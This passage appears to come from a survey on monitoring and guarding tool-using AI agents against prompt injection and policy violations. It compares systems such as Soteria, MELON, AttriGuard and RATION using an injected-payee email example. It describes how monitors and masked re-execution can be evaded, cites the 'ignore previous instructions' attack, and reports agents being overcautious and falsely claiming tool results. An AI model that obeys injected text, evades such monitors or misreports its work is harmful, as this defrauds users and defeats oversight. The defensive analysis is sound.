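A monitor is also limited to the events its designer chose to record. Barke and Murali give the example of an agent that must read an email before replying to it. If the agent reads the email, leaks a password and then replies, it still satisfies the rule. Similarly, the payment rule above does not stop the agent from forwarding the bank statement. One remedy is to refuse every action that no rule explicitly allows.

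The log of actions can be ambiguous when agents delegate work. Suppose a rule forbids acquiring a file twice without releasing it in between, and an agent hands its file to a sub-agent. Depending on how the software defines a release, the log may show the first agent releasing the file before the sub-agent starts or after it finishes. Only the first order satisfies the rule, although the agents did the same thing in both cases.

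### How Soteria works

Soteria, He and colleagues' system, combines a monitor with a plan that it tries to prove correct in advance. During a one-time setup, a language model reads the company's written policy and the tool definitions, then drafts two kinds of formal rules. A *tool contract* states what must be true of a tool's inputs before a call and of its output afterwards. For `pay`, the contract might require a positive amount as input and a confirmation number as output. A *policy specification* relates calls to one another. Under the airline's rule about flown trips, every call to cancel a reservation must come after a check on the same reservation that found no flown flights. A specification can also require that a value come from an earlier result, for example that a refund amount come from a lookup of the reservation.

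People then compare the draft with the policy clause by clause and correct or add rules. This took a few hours for each of the three benchmarks that He and colleagues used. The finished sets contain 24, 33 and 41 rules.

For each request, Soteria then works as follows:

1. The planner writes a plan made up of states. Each state makes at most one tool call and then moves to another state, depending on conditions called *guards*. Every path ends either in success or in a safe stop. For standard procedures such as cancellations, the planner can use ready-made *sub-plans* that Soteria has already verified.
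2. Soteria translates the plan into Dafny, a programming language with a verifier that can prove properties of a program without running it. It tries to prove that every call satisfies its contract, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every possible path complies with the policy.
3. If a proof fails, the planner receives the error and repairs the plan. It has eight attempts.
4. The executor, also a language model, receives the plan as a *worklist*. This is a flowchart that gets shorter as results arrive.
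5. Before each call runs, a monitor called *SpecMonitor* checks it against the contracts and the policy.

In a simplified form, the plan for the electricity errand might be:

```
read bill b
status = payment_status(b)
if status is "unpaid"   pay(b), then send_email(accountant, receipt)
otherwise               stop and tell the user
```

To prove that actions happen in the right order, Soteria adds a step counter to the Dafny program and a log for each relevant tool, which records the tool's calls with their arguments and results. At the end of every path, Dafny must prove that the logs satisfy each policy specification. If the planner had left out the second line above, one path would contain a payment but no status check. The proof would fail, and Soteria would reject the plan before the agent had called any tool.

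Suppose `payment_status` returns "paid" during the run. The worklist drops the payment branch, leaving only the last line for the executor. The executor can still call other tools, because the worklist is only guidance.

The proof assumes that the tools follow their contracts, so it can't protect against a hostile `payment_status` tool that always returns "unpaid". When a result visibly breaks a contract, Soteria aborts the run, but by then the tool has already acted.

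The proof also tracks which tool each value came from, but not which call to that tool. This leaves much the same gap as VIGIL's record of sources, since a rule that the account must come from `read_email` would accept 4471.

### When the proof is incomplete

If the planner runs out of attempts or Dafny fails to find a proof in time, Soteria uses the plan for which it could prove the most. It adds the unproved rules to the executor's prompt as warnings and leaves the monitor to enforce them.

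The monitor adds the proposed call to the trace so far and tests whether the longer trace would break a rule. This is much easier than the proof, which has to cover every possible trace rather than one actual trace. In He and colleagues' example, the agent looks up a reservation and tries to cancel it straight away. The monitor finds that the trace contains no check for flown flights, blocks the cancellation and reports the missing check to the agent. The agent makes the check, and its second attempt to cancel passes.

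Some rules depend on a call's own result, so the monitor can't fully evaluate them until the tool has run. It evaluates liveness rules when the task ends. In both cases it can report a violation but can't prevent it.

Soteria also has a strict mode that allows only the calls in the plan's current state and requires a complete proof. This mode would block an agent from looking up a second reservation partway through a cancellation, even if the user had also asked for the lookup. In the normal mode, the monitor allows the lookup because it breaks no rule.

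### Soteria's results

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 50 airline tasks, 114 retail tasks and 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long office and computer jobs. They compared it with several other systems, including AgentSpec, a 2025 monitor whose rules developers write by hand. Each rule specifies an action that triggers it and a condition to test.

The first number in each cell below is the percentage of tasks the agent completed, and the second is the percentage it completed without breaking a rule. The two percentages are the same with Soteria.

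| Benchmark and model | No guardrail | AgentSpec | Soteria |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airline, GPT-5.4-mini | 48.0 / 34.0 | 60.0 / 50.0 | 60.0 |
| Airline, Gemini 3 Flash | 52.0 / 28.0 | 50.0 / 36.0 | 62.0 |
| Airline, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.0 / 30.0 | 56.0 / 26.0 | 70.0 |
| Airline, Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.0 / 52.0 | 62.0 / 56.0 | 88.0 |
| Retail, GPT-5.4-mini | 27.2 / 20.2 | 23.7 / 19.3 | 35.1 |
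| Retail, Gemini 3 Flash | 37.7 / 34.2 | 39.5 / 32.5 | 45.6 |
| Retail, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.6 / 31.6 | 34.2 / 29.8 | 56.1 |
| Retail, Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.5 / 46.5 | 44.7 / 37.7 | 90.4 |
| Toolathlon, GPT-5.4-mini | 11.6 / 2.3 | 2.3 / 0.0 | 11.6 |
| Toolathlon, Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 / 2.3 | 9.3 / 0.0 | 16.3 |
| Toolathlon, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.3 / 4.7 | 20.9 / 2.3 | 9.3 |
| Toolathlon, Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.2 / 11.6 | 27.9 / 9.3 | 18.6 |

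Soteria broke no rules in any of these tests. As with CapLite's audit, this doesn't show that the rules are complete, because He and colleagues scored violations with the same rules the monitor enforces. They also corrected some rules and added others while auditing the results.

The completion rates are better evidence. Opus 4.6 completed 90.4% of the retail tasks with Soteria and 53.5% without it. Without Soteria, the agent was often too cautious. It made the required change in only 57% of the retail tasks that needed one, and in 23 tasks it transferred the customer to a human. When a plan specified the change, the agent made it every time.

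He and colleagues conclude that safety and utility "need not be traded off", but on Toolathlon, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 completed fewer tasks with Soteria than without it. Many of this benchmark's rules cover good working habits, such as reading a file back after writing it. An agent that skips this step may still produce the right file, so a low score for clean completion doesn't necessarily mean that the agent did any damage.

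He and colleagues also added the parts of Soteria one at a time, using the airline tasks:

| Version | Violations (GPT-5.4-mini / Gemini 3 Flash) | Completed without violations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unverified plan | 13 / 27 | 44% / 32% |
| Verified plan | 10 / 24 | 46% / 32% |
| Verified plan with sub-plans | 12 / 22 | 50% / 38% |
| The same, with the monitor | 0 / 0 | 60% / 62% |

The proof alone prevented few violations because the executor could deviate from the plan. Most of the benefit came from the monitor. Sub-plans did make the proofs much easier to find. Soteria fully verified 65 of 68 plans with sub-plans, compared with 38 of 60 without.

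Soteria's advantage over a simpler monitor may be small for weaker models. When He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini and only three planning attempts, Soteria completed 50.8% of tasks cleanly on average and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. But AgentSpec still let through 4.4 violations per run of 50 tasks.

Planning is also expensive in conversations, since Soteria makes a new plan whenever the user replies. An airline task with Opus 4.6 cost $0.80, compared with $0.32 for the undefended agent. Toolathlon tasks need only one plan, and their cost fell from $0.97 to $0.43. The monitor's checks took negligible time.

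None of these tests included an attacker, so they measure how well Soteria prevents an agent from breaking policy by mistake, not how well it resists injected text.

### Writing the rules or learning them

Hand-written rules are limited by the language they are written in. He and colleagues translated their own specifications into AgentSpec's format, and the agents still committed between 7 and 21 violations on the airline tasks, depending on the model. The translation probably lost some of the relations between calls. Because a rival team did the translation, this is weak evidence of what AgentSpec can do with rules written for it. Asking a language model to judge each call against the written policy worked even worse. The model judge reduced airline violations from 29 to 23 with GPT-5.4-mini and didn't reduce them at all with Gemini 3 Flash or Opus 4.6.

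Someone also has to know the rules in order to write them. Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-SENTRY*, instead learn limits from an agent's earlier runs. Their system is meant for agents with a narrow job, such as a bank's assistant, which tend to repeat the same patterns. It works like this:

1. It collects traces from normal runs and from runs under attack.
2. It reduces each trace to a pattern, which records the lookups that came before each action and whether the action's data came from the user or from a lookup. It ignores the actual values.
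3. It sorts the patterns into those typical of normal use, those typical of attacks, and those that occur in both.
4. When the agent proposes an action, the system compares its pattern with the stored ones. Lookups run without a check.
5. If the pattern is new or ambiguous, a model judges whether the action fits the user's request. This model receives the request and the tool calls, but not the content that the agent retrieved.

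For example, an email agent rarely forwards a message and then deletes it, so this sequence may be a sign that an attacker is removing traces. Sequeira and colleagues report that the system stopped over 90% of attacks in their own benchmark while preserving up to 95% of utility. On AgentDojo, it stopped over 96% of attacks and preserved up to 98% of utility.

A payment to account 4471 would be a hard case for this design. As with a payment to the supplier's account, the agent reads its email and then pays an account it found there. If that pattern is typical of normal use, nothing triggers a closer check. If the pattern is ambiguous, the model would miss what Anthropic's classifier misses. A second payment after the same lookups may also match the pattern of the first.

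### State machines built from old runs

*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez et al., 2026) builds a state machine directly from past traces. It reduces each message to an activity, such as searching, editing or running code, and creates one state for each activity. If editing ever followed searching, the machine gets a transition from searching to editing. The software removes transitions that occurred only once, unless they are the only way out of a state. The resulting machines have between 7 and 43 states and take milliseconds to build.

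The machine also estimates how likely each next step is. If C(q, a) is the number of times activity a followed state q, and there are |A| activities in total, the estimated probability is

P(a | q) = (C(q, a) + 1) / (Σ C(q, a′) + |A|),

where the sum covers all activities a′. The *surprise* of a step is −log₂ P(a | q), so a run that takes many unusual steps gets a high average.

This machine stores only the last activity, so it can't record that a customer's return was confirmed ten steps ago or that the agent has already spent €180. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could also construct a trace in which every pair of neighbouring steps looks normal. The machine therefore can't replace the payment rule above, which depends on what happened earlier.

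Checking only whether a run fits the machine is useless for predicting failure, because failed runs mostly use the same transitions as successful ones. Cho and colleagues get better predictions by combining surprise with other features, such as message lengths and the error rate in each state. Given the complete traces of one failed and one successful run, their classifier ranks the failed one as riskier between 70% and 94% of the time, depending on the dataset. Accuracy is lower early in a run. For SWE-agent, a coding agent, the figure is 80% with complete traces but 66% with only the first quarter of each run.

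### How useful the alarms are

For use during a run, Cho and colleagues also tested a much simpler signal, the *cycle rate*, which measures how much an agent goes round in circles. They raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. The results for SWE-agent are:

| Threshold | Alarms that are correct (precision) | Failures caught (recall) | Average point of the alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.957 | 100% | 11.3% | 59% of the way through |
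| 0.917 | 95.6% | 38.9% | 63% |
| 0.842 | 90.5% | 65.3% | 47% |
| 0.750 | 86.4% | 85.2% | 39% |

Since 84.3% of these runs fail, 1,000 of them would include 843 failures and 157 successes. The lowest threshold (last row) would catch 718 of the failures but also flag about 113 of the successful runs, a false-positive rate of 72%. Flagging the same number of runs at random would catch almost as many failures. On F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, Cho and colleagues' main monitor, which combines the cycle rate with a second rule, scores slightly below a monitor that flags every run (0.904 versus 0.914).

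The highest threshold is more useful because it could stop about one in nine of the runs that would fail, without interrupting any that would succeed. But the zero false-alarm rate is probably based on only about 60 successful runs, so the true rate could be a few percent. The right threshold also depends on how much harm a false alarm does.

The signal doesn't transfer well to other tasks. Runs flagged by the two-rule monitor were 1.27 times as likely to fail as the average run on airline tasks, but slightly less likely than average to fail on retail tasks. In web navigation, successful runs contain more loops than failed ones, so the same rule would tend to flag the successful runs.

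Failure is also different from harm. A coding agent that keeps repeating the same steps wastes money but may change nothing important, while an agent that pays a stranger can finish quickly and in the usual order. Alarms of this kind are better suited to stopping failing runs or choosing traces for a person to review than to deciding whether to allow a payment.

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, reports a similarly negative result for a monitor that uses fixed rules and withholds the agent's answer if the trace looks suspicious. The monitor takes about 7 microseconds per trace. It reduced the number of wrong answers, but no more than withholding the same share of answers at random.

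The monitor had looked useful under an earlier scoring method, which compared answers with reference texts that described the task but didn't contain the right answer, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai". Gurram replaced these texts with code that works out the correct tool results, and rescored 33,583 traces from 13 agents. The agents' prompts listed the tools but not their parameters. This caused many errors that a better setup would avoid, so the monitor might perform differently elsewhere.

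Another of Gurram's experiments suggests why such monitors struggle. He changed one argument in the agent's first tool call to a wrong but valid value, such as a different city or patient, and the share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. A run about the wrong patient can call the same tools in the same order as a correct run, so a monitor that checks only the sequence cannot detect the error.

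Agents sometimes report results without calling any tool. One model did this in up to 42.5% of traces. If an agent claims to have paid the electricity bill but never called `pay`, the monitor has no call to block. The software can still catch the false claim by comparing the final report with the trace before the user receives the report.

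## Comparing a second run or a second model

A payment to account 4471 follows the usual order of calls, so a monitor that checks the trace may not block it. *Differential execution* runs the same step twice under different conditions, or on two models, and compares the proposed actions.

Researchers have tested the first version, which reruns one model under changed conditions, as a defence against injection. The second version would compare models from different *tiers* (levels of size, price and capability). It seems to have no published security test, so the evidence is indirect.

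### Masking the user's request

An agent doing its job needs the user's request to decide what to do next. An agent that has obeyed an injection is following the injected text, so it would probably make the same call without the request. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, turn this into a test called masked re-execution. At each step, it works as follows:

1. The agent proposes its next tool calls in the ordinary way. This is the original run.
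2. MELON writes a second prompt that leaves out the user's request and the agent's earlier actions. It joins all the tool results so far into one text and adds a neutral task, such as "Summarize the provided content. If there are any instructions, execute them."
3. The same model answers this prompt. MELON doesn't execute the tool calls from this masked run. It adds them to a cache, which holds every call the masked run has proposed since the task began.
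4. MELON describes each call in words and converts the description into a vector, φ. It leaves out some arguments. For `send_email`, it keeps the recipient and ignores the content.
5. It compares each call c from the original run with each cached call h:

sim(c, h) = φ(c)·φ(h) / (|φ(c)| |φ(h)|).

If any similarity exceeds 0.8, MELON stops the agent before the call runs.

Suppose the agent in the electricity errand has read both emails. If it proposes forwarding the bank statement in both the masked run and the original run, MELON stops it. If it proposes this only in the masked run, and in the original run ignores the stranger and pays the supplier, the errand can continue. MELON doesn't stop the agent for every call in the masked run because that would also stop agents that had resisted the attack.

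The cache handles differences in timing between the two runs. The masked run has no user task to complete, so it may propose forwarding the statement immediately, while the original run pays the bill first. Without the cache, attack success with GPT-4o rose from 0.95% to 1.75%. It rose to 17.33% when MELON compared the model's whole responses instead of only the tool calls, because the accompanying text differs between the runs even when the calls match. Changing the threshold between 0.5 and 0.9 made little difference.

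### What MELON catches and misses

Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on AgentDojo's 629 cases with four kinds of attack. The table gives averages over the attacks, first without a defence and then with MELON:

| Model | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 80.41% → 68.04% | 69.08% → 58.78% | 16.06% → 0.24% |
| o3-mini | 57.73% → 50.52% | 46.50% → 36.29% | 15.78% → 0.95% |
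| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.88% → 63.92% | 54.65% → 46.30% | 28.50% → 1.27% |

With GPT-4o, MELON raised false alarms on 9 of the 97 harmless tasks. In all nine, the user had asked the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a web page. Zhu and colleagues argue that these are real security risks, not errors. The risk justifies a warning, but the user still wanted the task done.

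The electricity bill is also an outside instruction, so the masked run may well propose `pay(2210, €84.20)`. MELON would then block the correct payment. It might also block it if the masked run proposed paying account 4471, because the descriptions of the two payments differ by only four digits.

Zhu and colleagues also examined 66 attacks that MELON missed. In 48 of them, the attacker's goal needed no tool call, as when the agent only had to recommend an expensive purchase. In another 10, the original run reused information it already had, while the masked run proposed fetching it again, so the calls didn't match. In the other 8, a model invented information or called a tool that didn't exist.

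An attacker who knows about the masked run can also write an instruction that applies only when the user has made a certain request. The stranger's email already contains one, addressed to any assistant handling the bill. In the masked run, nobody has asked the model to handle a bill, so it might only summarise the email.

The word "provable" in MELON's full title refers to an extension that repeats the masked run with n different neutral tasks and averages the similarity scores. If harmless actions have an expected score of μ and the alarm threshold is θ, the chance of a false alarm is at most exp(−2n(θ − μ)²). With n = 100, θ = 0.5 and μ = 0.3, this is about 0.03%. The paper gives a slightly lower figure, which doesn't follow from its formula. But the bound requires the scores to be independent, and the same model reads the same hostile text 100 times. If the text is written so that masked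 runs ignore it, adding more runs won't help much.

### Keeping the request and weakening the content

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reverses the test by keeping the user's request and rewriting the tool results so that they are less likely to steer the agent. After this change, the agent should still make the calls that the user's request supports, but not those that depend on the attacker's phrasing.

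In the standard setting, a model rewrites each tool result, turning structured data that resembles a tool call into ordinary sentences and commands into reports. For example, "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report should ..." The agent's model then repeats the step with the rewritten results. This *shadow run* includes the agent's real earlier actions, which prevents the two runs from diverging over several steps.

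AttriGuard compares each proposed call with the calls from the shadow run:

1. If the shadow run doesn't use that tool, AttriGuard blocks the call.
2. If the tool and arguments match exactly, apart from formatting, the call runs.
3. If only the arguments differ, another model judges whether the call still fits the request. It receives the request, the proposed call and the shadow run's alternatives.

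This resembles PlanGuard's check, except that the judge doesn't receive the agent's reasoning.

None of the four fixed attacks succeeded against AttriGuard with Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B. Benign utility rose from 57.61% to 67.39% with Gemini and fell from 59.78% to 54.35% with Llama. In another test, an attacker could make up to 200 attempts on each of 61 cases, with feedback from the defence. With Gemini, the attacker eventually succeeded in 82% of cases against MELON and 6.6% against AttriGuard. AttriGuard's own designers ran this comparison, but it is a strong reason not to rely on MELON's low attack success rates in tests with fixed attacks. MELON also did poorly against the tool-stream attacks in VIGIL's tests.

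AttriGuard may still miss a swapped account number. The rewriting is meant to preserve facts, so the shadow run could read that, according to the text, customers must now pay into account 4471, and then propose the same payment. The AttriGuard paper (He et al.) excludes cases where the user lets outside content fully determine the detail the attacker wants to control. A request to pay whatever account an inbox message specifies is close to such a case.

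### Giving the step to another tier

In the two-model design, the agent's model and a model from another tier receive the same step. If they propose different actions, the system treats the disagreement as a sign that something may be wrong. The hope is that an attack or a mistake will affect only one of the models.

The nearest tested system is SpecAgent, from *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which was designed to reduce running costs. A small model with 4 billion parameters does the routine work and runs read-only calls freely, but stops before its first call that would change something. A model with 397 billion parameters then reads the history and the steps since the last review, accepts the steps before the first bad one, and replaces that one.

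SpecAgent completed 86.0% of airline tasks, the same as the large model alone, while the small model completed 80.0%. On retail tasks, SpecAgent completed 87.7%, the large model 88.6% and the small model 80.4%. SpecAgent fell further behind the large model on long business workflows, where it completed 10.5%, the large model 15.2% and the small model 6.8%. So a review by a stronger model can correct many honest mistakes, but it doesn't always bring a weak agent up to the stronger model's level.

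These tests included no attacks. The large model also reads the tool results, so the stranger's email could fool it as well. SpecAgent doesn't measure how often two models would independently choose the same action, because the large model reviews a finished proposal.

### How often models differ without an attack

*Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) used a faster model to predict an agent's next action, so that the software could start on it early. The prediction was correct at most 55% of the time, so a check that flagged every mismatch would have flagged at least 45% of steps even though there was no attack. The tasks included games, shopping and web search, so the rate may be different elsewhere.

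Models also differ in how much they do. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda et al., 2026) reports tests of an office automation agent with several models, which averaged between 0.5 and 1.8 changes per run. In another of the paper's tests, a single model judging database conversions changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items, even though it was set to minimise randomness. Disagreement between two models therefore means little unless it is clearly more common than disagreement between two runs of the same model, which a developer should measure first.

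Suppose each of two models independently picks a harmless variant, such as a different search term, in 10% of steps. Both take the standard action in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of steps, so at least one picks a variant in the other 19%. The electricity errand has four calls, so it would contain a variant 57% of the time. If the system compared only the two calls with side effects, it would encounter a variant 34% of the time.

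### Why agreement is weak evidence

Suppose an attack fools a weaker model in 30% of attempts and a stronger one in 10%. If the failures are independent, both models are fooled in 0.3 × 0.1 = 3% of attempts. But if every attempt that fools the stronger model also fools the weaker one, both are fooled in 10% of attempts.

The value of the comparison depends on which model is the agent. The table shows how many attacks per 100 attempts would get past it, if fooled models always propose the same action:

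| Agent | No comparison | Independent failures | Nested failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weaker model | 30 | 3 | 10 |
| Stronger model | 10 | 3 | 10 |

If every attack that fools a stronger agent also fools a weaker second model, adding the second model doesn't protect the agent. Fooled models are also likely to agree on the details, because the attacker supplies the recipient and the account number.

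The more expensive model isn't always harder to fool. In the AttriGuard tests, an "ignore previous instructions" attack succeeded in 1.5% of attempts against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash and 11.3% against Llama 3.3 70B. An attack that named the tools to call succeeded more often against Gemini (32.9%) than against Llama (18.8%). This second attack would fool both models in 6.2% of attempts if their failures were independent, and in 18.8% if every attempt that fooled Llama also fooled Gemini. The published rates don't show which figure is closer to the truth, so a developer would have to run both models on the same attacks and count how often both fail.

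### What studies of shared errors found

Software engineers have long faced a similar problem with *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately and a vote among their outputs decides each result. In a 1986 experiment with 27 programmers, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that the programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

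In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI. They combined five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed a screening test. They ran each program on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many of these shared failures came from parts of the specification that were especially difficult or ambiguous.

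A majority vote among three programs still reduced failures to 131 inputs, from an average of 387 for a single program. But random inputs are an easier test than an attack, because an attacker can search for text that fools every model. An unclear request could also lead several agents to the same mistake. If the inbox contains this quarter's bill and last quarter's, two models could both pick the wrong one.

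Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested models as reviewers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. The same model and three others then reviewed them in 900 sessions. The main comparison gave each piece two reviews:

| Reviewers | Planted errors found |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 twice, in new sessions | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
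| Claude Opus 4.6 once and GPT-5.4 once | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |

The mixed pair found significantly more errors than two reviews by the original model. But it didn't do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the benefit may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. The two models' findings also weren't independent. If they had been, the mixed pair would have found about 96 errors.

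A cheap second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did worse than the original model in a new session. Its reviews had an F1 score of 24.0%, or 27.0% when it received the work without the original request, compared with 28.6% for the original model. The reviewers from other developers also objected to features they didn't know. Song attributes 187 of their 1,995 false alarms to such biases, and in 136 of these the reviewer claimed that a feature or tool didn't exist. An older second model might reject a legitimate call for the same reason.

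The study is small, and its data have problems. Song excluded one set of reviews because its origin was uncertain, and used an automatic matcher to determine which errors the reviewers had found, but nobody checked the matches by hand. The 56.7% is the highest result among several pairs of runs, the lowest of which was 44.7%. Still, the overlap between models is consistent with a larger analysis that Song cites. Kim and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models and found that, on one set of benchmarks, when two models both made an error, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were more strongly correlated.

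Using a different model can make a second opinion more independent, and so can giving the second model less information, as Anthropic does with its classifier. In Song's study, a fresh session with the same model found much the same errors as before, while another model's findings overlapped less. That favours a different model for catching ordinary mistakes. For injections, withholding the hostile text is probably more important, even though the second model then can't check the account number against the bill.

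### Comparing effects, not wording

In SpecAgent, the large model accepts any valid step, even if it would have chosen a different one. When Wang and colleagues required an exact match with the model's own choice, success on retail tasks fell from 87.7% to 82.5% and computation rose by 70%. In AttriGuard, replacing the third step of the comparison with strict matching lowered benign utility from 70.59% to 64.71% with GPT-4.1-mini and did not improve security against the attack tested.

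Loose matching has opposite effects in different designs. In MELON, a match raises an alarm, so a looser comparison stops more calls. When a match between two models lets a call through, a looser comparison makes the check easier to pass. Similarity of wording is therefore a poor test for payments:

| First model | Second model | Wording | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `pay(2210, €84.20)` | `bank_transfer(2210, €84.20)` | Different tool | Same payment |
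| `pay(2210, €84.20)` | `pay(4471, €84.20)` | Almost identical | Different recipient |
| `send_email(accountant, receipt)` | `send_email(accountant, receipt and bank statement)` | Same tool and recipient | Reveals more data |

A developer can compare effects in four steps:

1. Set aside calls that only read, unless they could send data out, for example in a web address.
2. Convert the other calls to a standard form, with permanent identifiers for people and accounts, and the same units for dates and amounts.
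3. For each call, list what it would change, who would receive money or data, how much money would move, and which data would leave.
4. Require an exact match on these points, and let a model judge only the wording of messages.

The two models may also act in a different order. If one proposes `payment_status` and the other `pay`, the first may just be checking the status before paying. The system can let the read-only call run and then query both models again. If both models propose several changes, the system can compare the full lists. MELON's cache serves a similar purpose.

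The arguments of some calls, such as shell commands, don't show what the call will do. Software can run both versions of the call on separate copies of the data and compare what changed. *Lumen-bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents, uses a sandbox in this way to check its scores. It gives the example of a call that looks harmful but does nothing, because it filters job candidates by a field that doesn't exist. A model can also write a careful refusal and then delete the file anyway. This method doesn't work for a bank transfer unless the bank offers a realistic test system, and the second run must never have access to the real accounts.

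### When to run the second model

The SpecAgent tests support checking only before actions that have side effects. When the large model also reviewed read-only steps, or messages to the user, the number of calls to it more than tripled, tasks took 2.5 to 3 times as long, and the agent completed slightly fewer of them.

A second model can reject most of what it reviews. On food-delivery tasks, SpecAgent's large model rejected about 77% of batches. That is tolerable when the large model can immediately supply a better step, but a system that asked users about every rejection would interrupt them too often.

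It makes sense to use ordinary code first, and to run a second model only if a call meets all of these conditions:

- It has a side effect that is hard to undo.
- The agent has read untrusted text, or had to guess what the user meant.
- Code can't settle the matter by comparing the call with the request or a trusted record.

In the electricity errand, searching and reading need no second run. The user typed the accountant's address, so code can check the email's recipient and that the only attachment is the receipt that `pay` returned. Code can also check the payment if account 2210 is on the user's list of approved payees. If it isn't, a second model can compare the bill with the stranger's message and may notice that the senders differ. Even if both models choose 4471, the agent should still ask the user.

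## Responding in proportion to an anomaly

The software around the agent could respond to a suspicious payment in several ways, such as logging it and letting it through, asking the user about account 4471, or ending the session. A *graduated response* ranks such options from mildest to strongest and chooses one based on the evidence and the stakes.

### The rungs and their costs

| Response | Main cost | What it can still prevent | Must the action be reversible? |
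| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log the action and let it run | Someone's time to read the log | Later harm only | Yes, or the log comes too late |
| Ask the agent to reconsider | Another model call | The proposed call, if the agent drops it | No |
| Restrict the agent's tools | Any work that needs those tools | Further calls to them | No |
| Simulate the tools' replies | Building the simulation, while the real task waits | All outside effects during the simulation | No |
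| Ask a person | Attention and delay | The proposed call, if the person spots the problem | No |
| Pause the session | Delay to the whole task | Everything until someone resumes it | No, but the task must be safe to leave half done |
| Roll back | Lost work, and code to undo each action | Lasting damage from earlier actions | Yes |
| Stop the session | The rest of the task | Everything the agent would have done next | No, but the task must be safe to leave half done |

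Rolling back is the only response that can repair something the agent has already done. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends stronger monitoring when the stakes are high, when the agent has a lot of freedom and when its actions are hard to reverse. It lists financial transactions, deletions and sent messages as irreversible. The payment and the email in the electricity errand are both on that list, so the response has to come before the agent does either.

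A developer can sometimes make such an action reversible for a while. If the software saves the email as a draft and schedules the payment for the next day, the user has a night to cancel them. Logging is then a reasonable response if someone reads the log in time. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, proposes the time to contain an attack as one of its security metrics.

### When an interruption is worth it

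Let p be the probability that an action does harm, L the loss if it does, and c the cost of interrupting. The software should interrupt when

p × L > c.

If a question takes €1 worth of the user's time and the loss would be €500, the agent should ask whenever the probability of harm is above 1/500, or 0.2%. The threshold is about 1.2% for the €84.20 electricity bill and 0.05% for a €2,000 heating invoice. A 1% chance that the account is wrong therefore justifies a question about the invoice but not about the bill.

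This simple version assumes that the interruption always prevents the harm. If it prevents only a share q, the expected gain is p × L × q − c, and the software can choose the response with the highest gain. The costs and shares below are invented, with p at 1%:

| Response | Cost | Share of harm prevented | Gain on the €84.20 bill | Gain on the €2,000 invoice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ask the agent to reconsider | €0.02 | 20% | €0.15 | €3.98 |
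| Ask the user | €1 | 80% | −€0.33 | €15.00 |
| Stop the session | €30 | 100% | −€29.16 | −€10.00 |

With these numbers, the agent should reconsider the small payment, and the user should decide about the large one. The stranger's email changes the result for the small payment by raising p. Messages about new bank details are a common form of fraud, so the chance that 4471 is the wrong account might well be 10% or more. The expected loss on the bill would then be at least €8.42, so asking is clearly worthwhile.

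The loss can also exceed the payment. If the agent saves 4471 as the supplier's account and pays a similar bill every month, a year's loss is about €1,010, and the threshold for asking falls to 0.1%. As with a spending limit, the software should also apply the rule to the running total. The hardest number to obtain is p, because a monitor's score isn't a probability until someone has calibrated it against real outcomes.

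### Blocking a call or holding it

Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *RATION*, match the response to the kind of rule that a call breaks. Their system, also called RATION, works like this:

1. Before the task starts, a model extracts hard rules from the user's request. These can be permitted values, a maximum for one call or a maximum for the whole task.
2. The model also assigns the request to a category, such as payments. Each category has a list of the tools used in past runs, along with three behavioural limits: on tool calls, on calls that change data or contact third parties, and on tokens. By default, each limit is the 95th percentile of past harmless runs.
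3. Ordinary code checks every call. If the call breaks a hard rule or uses an unlisted tool, the code blocks it and tells the agent which rule it broke.
4. If the call would exceed a behavioural limit, the code holds it for one check. The agent has to reread the request and then either propose the call again or drop it.
5. After each hold, that limit rises to 1.5 times its previous value.

The split makes sense because the user has stated the hard rules, while an unusually long run may only mean the task is difficult. In the electricity errand, RATION would block an attempt to forward the bank statement, because the user named the accountant as the recipient. If the behavioural limit were two writes, RATION would hold the third. A payment to account 4471 would pass, since the user didn't state an account and the swap adds no calls.

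Du and colleagues tested RATION on four sandboxed benchmarks. The hardest was DTap, which covers 14 domains and uses attacks generated by an AI agent. RATION reduced the attack success rate on DTap from 38.7% to 16.5% and left benign utility almost unchanged. On the other three, at most 1.4% of attacks succeeded. But they used GPT-4.1 for those three, partly because the newer GPT-5.4 already resisted nearly all the attacks on AgentDyn and AgentDojo without a defence.

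They also added the controls one at a time. Each cell gives the attack success rate first and utility under attack second:

| Controls | DTap, telecom tasks | AgentDyn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 42.3% / 80.6% | 53.7% / 55.1% |
| Hard rules for single calls | 17.2% / 79.3% | 22.4% / 59.4% |
| Hard limits on totals added | 14.7% / 78.5% | 9.1% / 63.0% |
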